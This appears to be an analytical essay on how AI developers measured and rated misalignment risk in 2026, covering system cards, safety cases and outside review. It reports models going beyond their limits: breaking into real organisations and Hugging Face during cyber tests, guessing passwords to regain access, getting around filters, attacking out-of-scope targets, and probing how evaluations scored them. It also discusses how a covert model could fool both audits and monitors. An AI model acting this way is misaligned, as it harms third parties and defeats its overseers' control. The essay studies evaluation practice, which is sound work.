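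Claude Opus 5 came out on 24 July. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports better scores than earlier models on the company's automated behavioural audit, which tests a model in many simulated scenarios. Anthropic rated the alignment risk as very low, though higher than for models before Mythos Preview. It based this rating mostly on comparisons with other models. Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already rated very low, and it showed no new worrying tendencies. In tests of covert action, it evaded detection less often than Mythos Preview but more often than some other recent models.

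Monitoring of Anthropic's own use of Opus 5 found attempts to get around safety filters or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the model's outputs. In one case, a service accidentally logged out an unfinished version of the model, which tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. Anthropic did not consider occasional actions like this a significant risk, because the model was trying to complete its user's task and had no aims of its own. But the percentage covers only one of the three factors. At a rate of 0.01%, 100 million outputs would include 10,000 attempts.

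The same system card has evidence that severity is rising. Anthropic gave each model 250 attempts to turn known crashes in a version of Firefox into a working attack. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 22 times, Opus 5 succeeded 131 times and Claude Mythos 5 succeeded 221 times. Anthropic had switched off its safeguards, and the test left out some of the browser's own protections, so the figures measure the models' skill, not what customers can do with them. Still, if one model's attacks succeed six times as often as another's, the number of break-ins stays the same only if it attempts unauthorised attacks one sixth as often. We can't tell from a better audit score whether the rate of attempts fell by that much.

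### What the scores had predicted

On 30 July, six days after releasing Opus 5, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models, including Mythos 5, had broken into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. Staff had misconfigured the tests, which dated back to April. Earlier in July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during another cybersecurity evaluation. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, investigated that case and reported in August 2026 that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the evaluation scored them.

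Anthropic's written warnings predicted this kind of event better than its scores did. The Mythos Preview report described a skilled model that sometimes worked around obstacles, which is roughly what happened. The audit scores measured the model's behaviour in simulated scenarios, so they couldn't show whether a test environment was cut off from the internet, and that was part of what went wrong. Anthropic had also treated rule-breaking for the sake of a task as a minor concern, but the Hugging Face attack suggests that it can do serious damage even if the agents have no long-term plan.

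Comparisons between models made the problem worse. Anthropic had judged Opus 5 partly by its similarity to Mythos 5, which circumvented restrictions about as often. That similarity became much less reassuring when Mythos 5 turned out to have breached a real organisation. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* criticises an earlier rating of "very low" on related grounds, because some of the reassuring conclusions rested on comparisons or tests that Anthropic's own findings had put in doubt. It claims only that some verdicts were more confident than the methods justified, not that Opus 4.8 was unsafe.

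In August, Anthropic raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low", and SiliconANGLE reports that the company attributed the change to the incidents. *System Card: Claude Fable 5.1 & Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) explains that the incidents had increased the company's uncertainty, which means its earlier estimate was too confident.

The next model again had the best audit results so far. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) adds that the model is much less likely than other recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse or that exceed the limits it has been given. Yet Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) keeps the rating at "low".

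| Date in 2026 | Model or document | Measured behaviour | Anthropic's rating of the risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Best-aligned model so far | Very low, but higher than for earlier models |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | Best audit scores so far | Very low, but higher than before Mythos Preview |
| 14 August | Risk Report on all models | | Low |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 | Best audit scores so far | Low |

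The ratings are not perfectly comparable. For Opus 5, Anthropic rated the risk of "significantly harmful outcomes" that misaligned models help to cause, and for Opus 5.5 it rated the risk of "catastrophic harm". If catastrophic harm is the narrower category, the real increase in Anthropic's estimate was larger than the two ratings suggest.

Opus 5.5 did well in its audit overall, but some results were mixed. When tested as an agent without the safeguards Anthropic adds in its products, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison and was the most willing to help with legitimate security work. In long conversations, it handled requests about biological weapons better than Opus 5 but did worse on surveillance and influence operations. These results mainly concern misuse, which a rating of misalignment risk doesn't cover.

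The tests themselves have clearly improved. Anthropic now includes longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents. Good scores on these should be better evidence of safe behaviour, at least for the kinds of incident that have already happened.

### GPT-6 Astra in simulated attacks

Two safety tests of the same model can give opposite results, as they did for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In OpenAI's simulated coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags as its predecessor. But The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that in the UK AI Security Institute's simulated cyberattacks, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that other people will install, so one success can spread to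 many victims.

The Institute tested a pre-release version of Astra in a fully simulated environment, with OpenAI's filters for dangerous cyber requests switched off. The 29.2% is therefore not an estimate of how often customers' agents will attack strangers. But in this setting, with nothing to stop it, Astra exceeded its assignment more than four times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol.

Both results can be accurate. Ordinary coding makes up far more of a model's work than cyberattacks do, so the halved rate applies to many more actions. But an unauthorised attack on widely used software could do more damage than thousands of small coding faults. Averaging the two results would require weights for how often the model does each kind of work and how severe the failures are, and neither test provides them.

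### A bad result that stopped a release

OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, to the public in October 2026. It shelved the release after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

A bad score can reduce harm by delaying a release, even though the model itself doesn't change. Suppose the current model causes 100 units of harm a year and its replacement would cause 160. Delaying the replacement by three months prevents 15 units. If OpenAI's tests had missed the fault, its published scores would have looked better and more people would have been harmed.

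Shelving a release reduces risk less if customers switch to a competitor's equally risky model. It also reduces only the risk from public use. The company can still run the model internally, and the July break-ins all happened in developers' own tests. OpenAI dealt with some of this internal risk separately. By 25 September it had said it would pause most other training and testing of its most capable models, and their use with tools, the Associated Press reported that month.

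By November OpenAI had a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra. Its low rate of cheating in Gray Swan's tests can't show whether OpenAI fixed the problem that stopped GPT-6.1, because cheating on a task is a different fault from going beyond what users have authorised. To find out, testers would have to run both versions on the internal tests that GPT-6.1 failed, preferably with some new scenarios in case OpenAI trained GPT-6.2 on the old ones.

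When decisions depend on safety scores, a bad result can cost a developer months of sales. That gives the developer a strong reason to fix the fault, but also a reason to look for a more favourable test. It helps if the developer says before testing which results would stop a release.

### Safety cases

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for a more complete way to justify such decisions. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each step. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants and railways. OpenAI's proposal covers training as well as finished products, which makes sense after a summer in which models did damage before release.

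A list of scores leaves readers to work out for themselves what the scores imply about harm. In a safety case, the developer has to spell this out and defend it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has much the same form. Its section on misalignment in high-stakes settings argues for eight claims, including these:

- The models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly.
- Expected harm from the misbehaviour Anthropic already knows about is low.
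- Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that nobody has noticed, is very unlikely.
- If such misalignment does exist, safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe.
- Anthropic has considered the important ways in which harm could happen.

Test scores mainly support some of these claims. Even the claim about unnoticed misalignment has four supporting arguments: Anthropic's alignment assessment, experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, and the way Anthropic trained the current models. A better audit score would strengthen only the first of these and do little for the claim about safeguards.

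Safety cases also make some hidden assumptions easier to check. A safety case for a cybersecurity test would have to state that the model can't reach real systems, and a reviewer could then ask someone to test that claim. A table of behaviour scores would leave it out. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend that something outside the model authorise its actions, with human confirmation for moderately risky actions and independent checks for the most dangerous ones. They also want safety cases to include measurements over long periods of realistic work.

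A safety case can still be wrong, and one common mistake is to treat its safeguards as independent. Suppose an audit and monitoring during use each miss severe misalignment 10% of the time. If they fail independently, both miss it only 1% of the time. But a model that is good at hiding its intentions might fool both for the same reason, and then the figure could be as high as 10%. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its argument that its models may have stronger covert abilities than it believes. It also acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it thinks, and that dangerous tendencies may appear suddenly in larger models.

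Developers also write their own safety cases, so outside review matters. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument on behalf of METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They call the review relatively lightweight and based it only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but it redacted nothing. Its feedback led to minor changes that did not alter the conclusions. Reviewers who see only the report can find gaps in its argument, but they can't check whether the evidence behind it is accurate. Jurkovic and colleagues expect different terms in future because Anthropic has announced that it will give independent evaluators more access.
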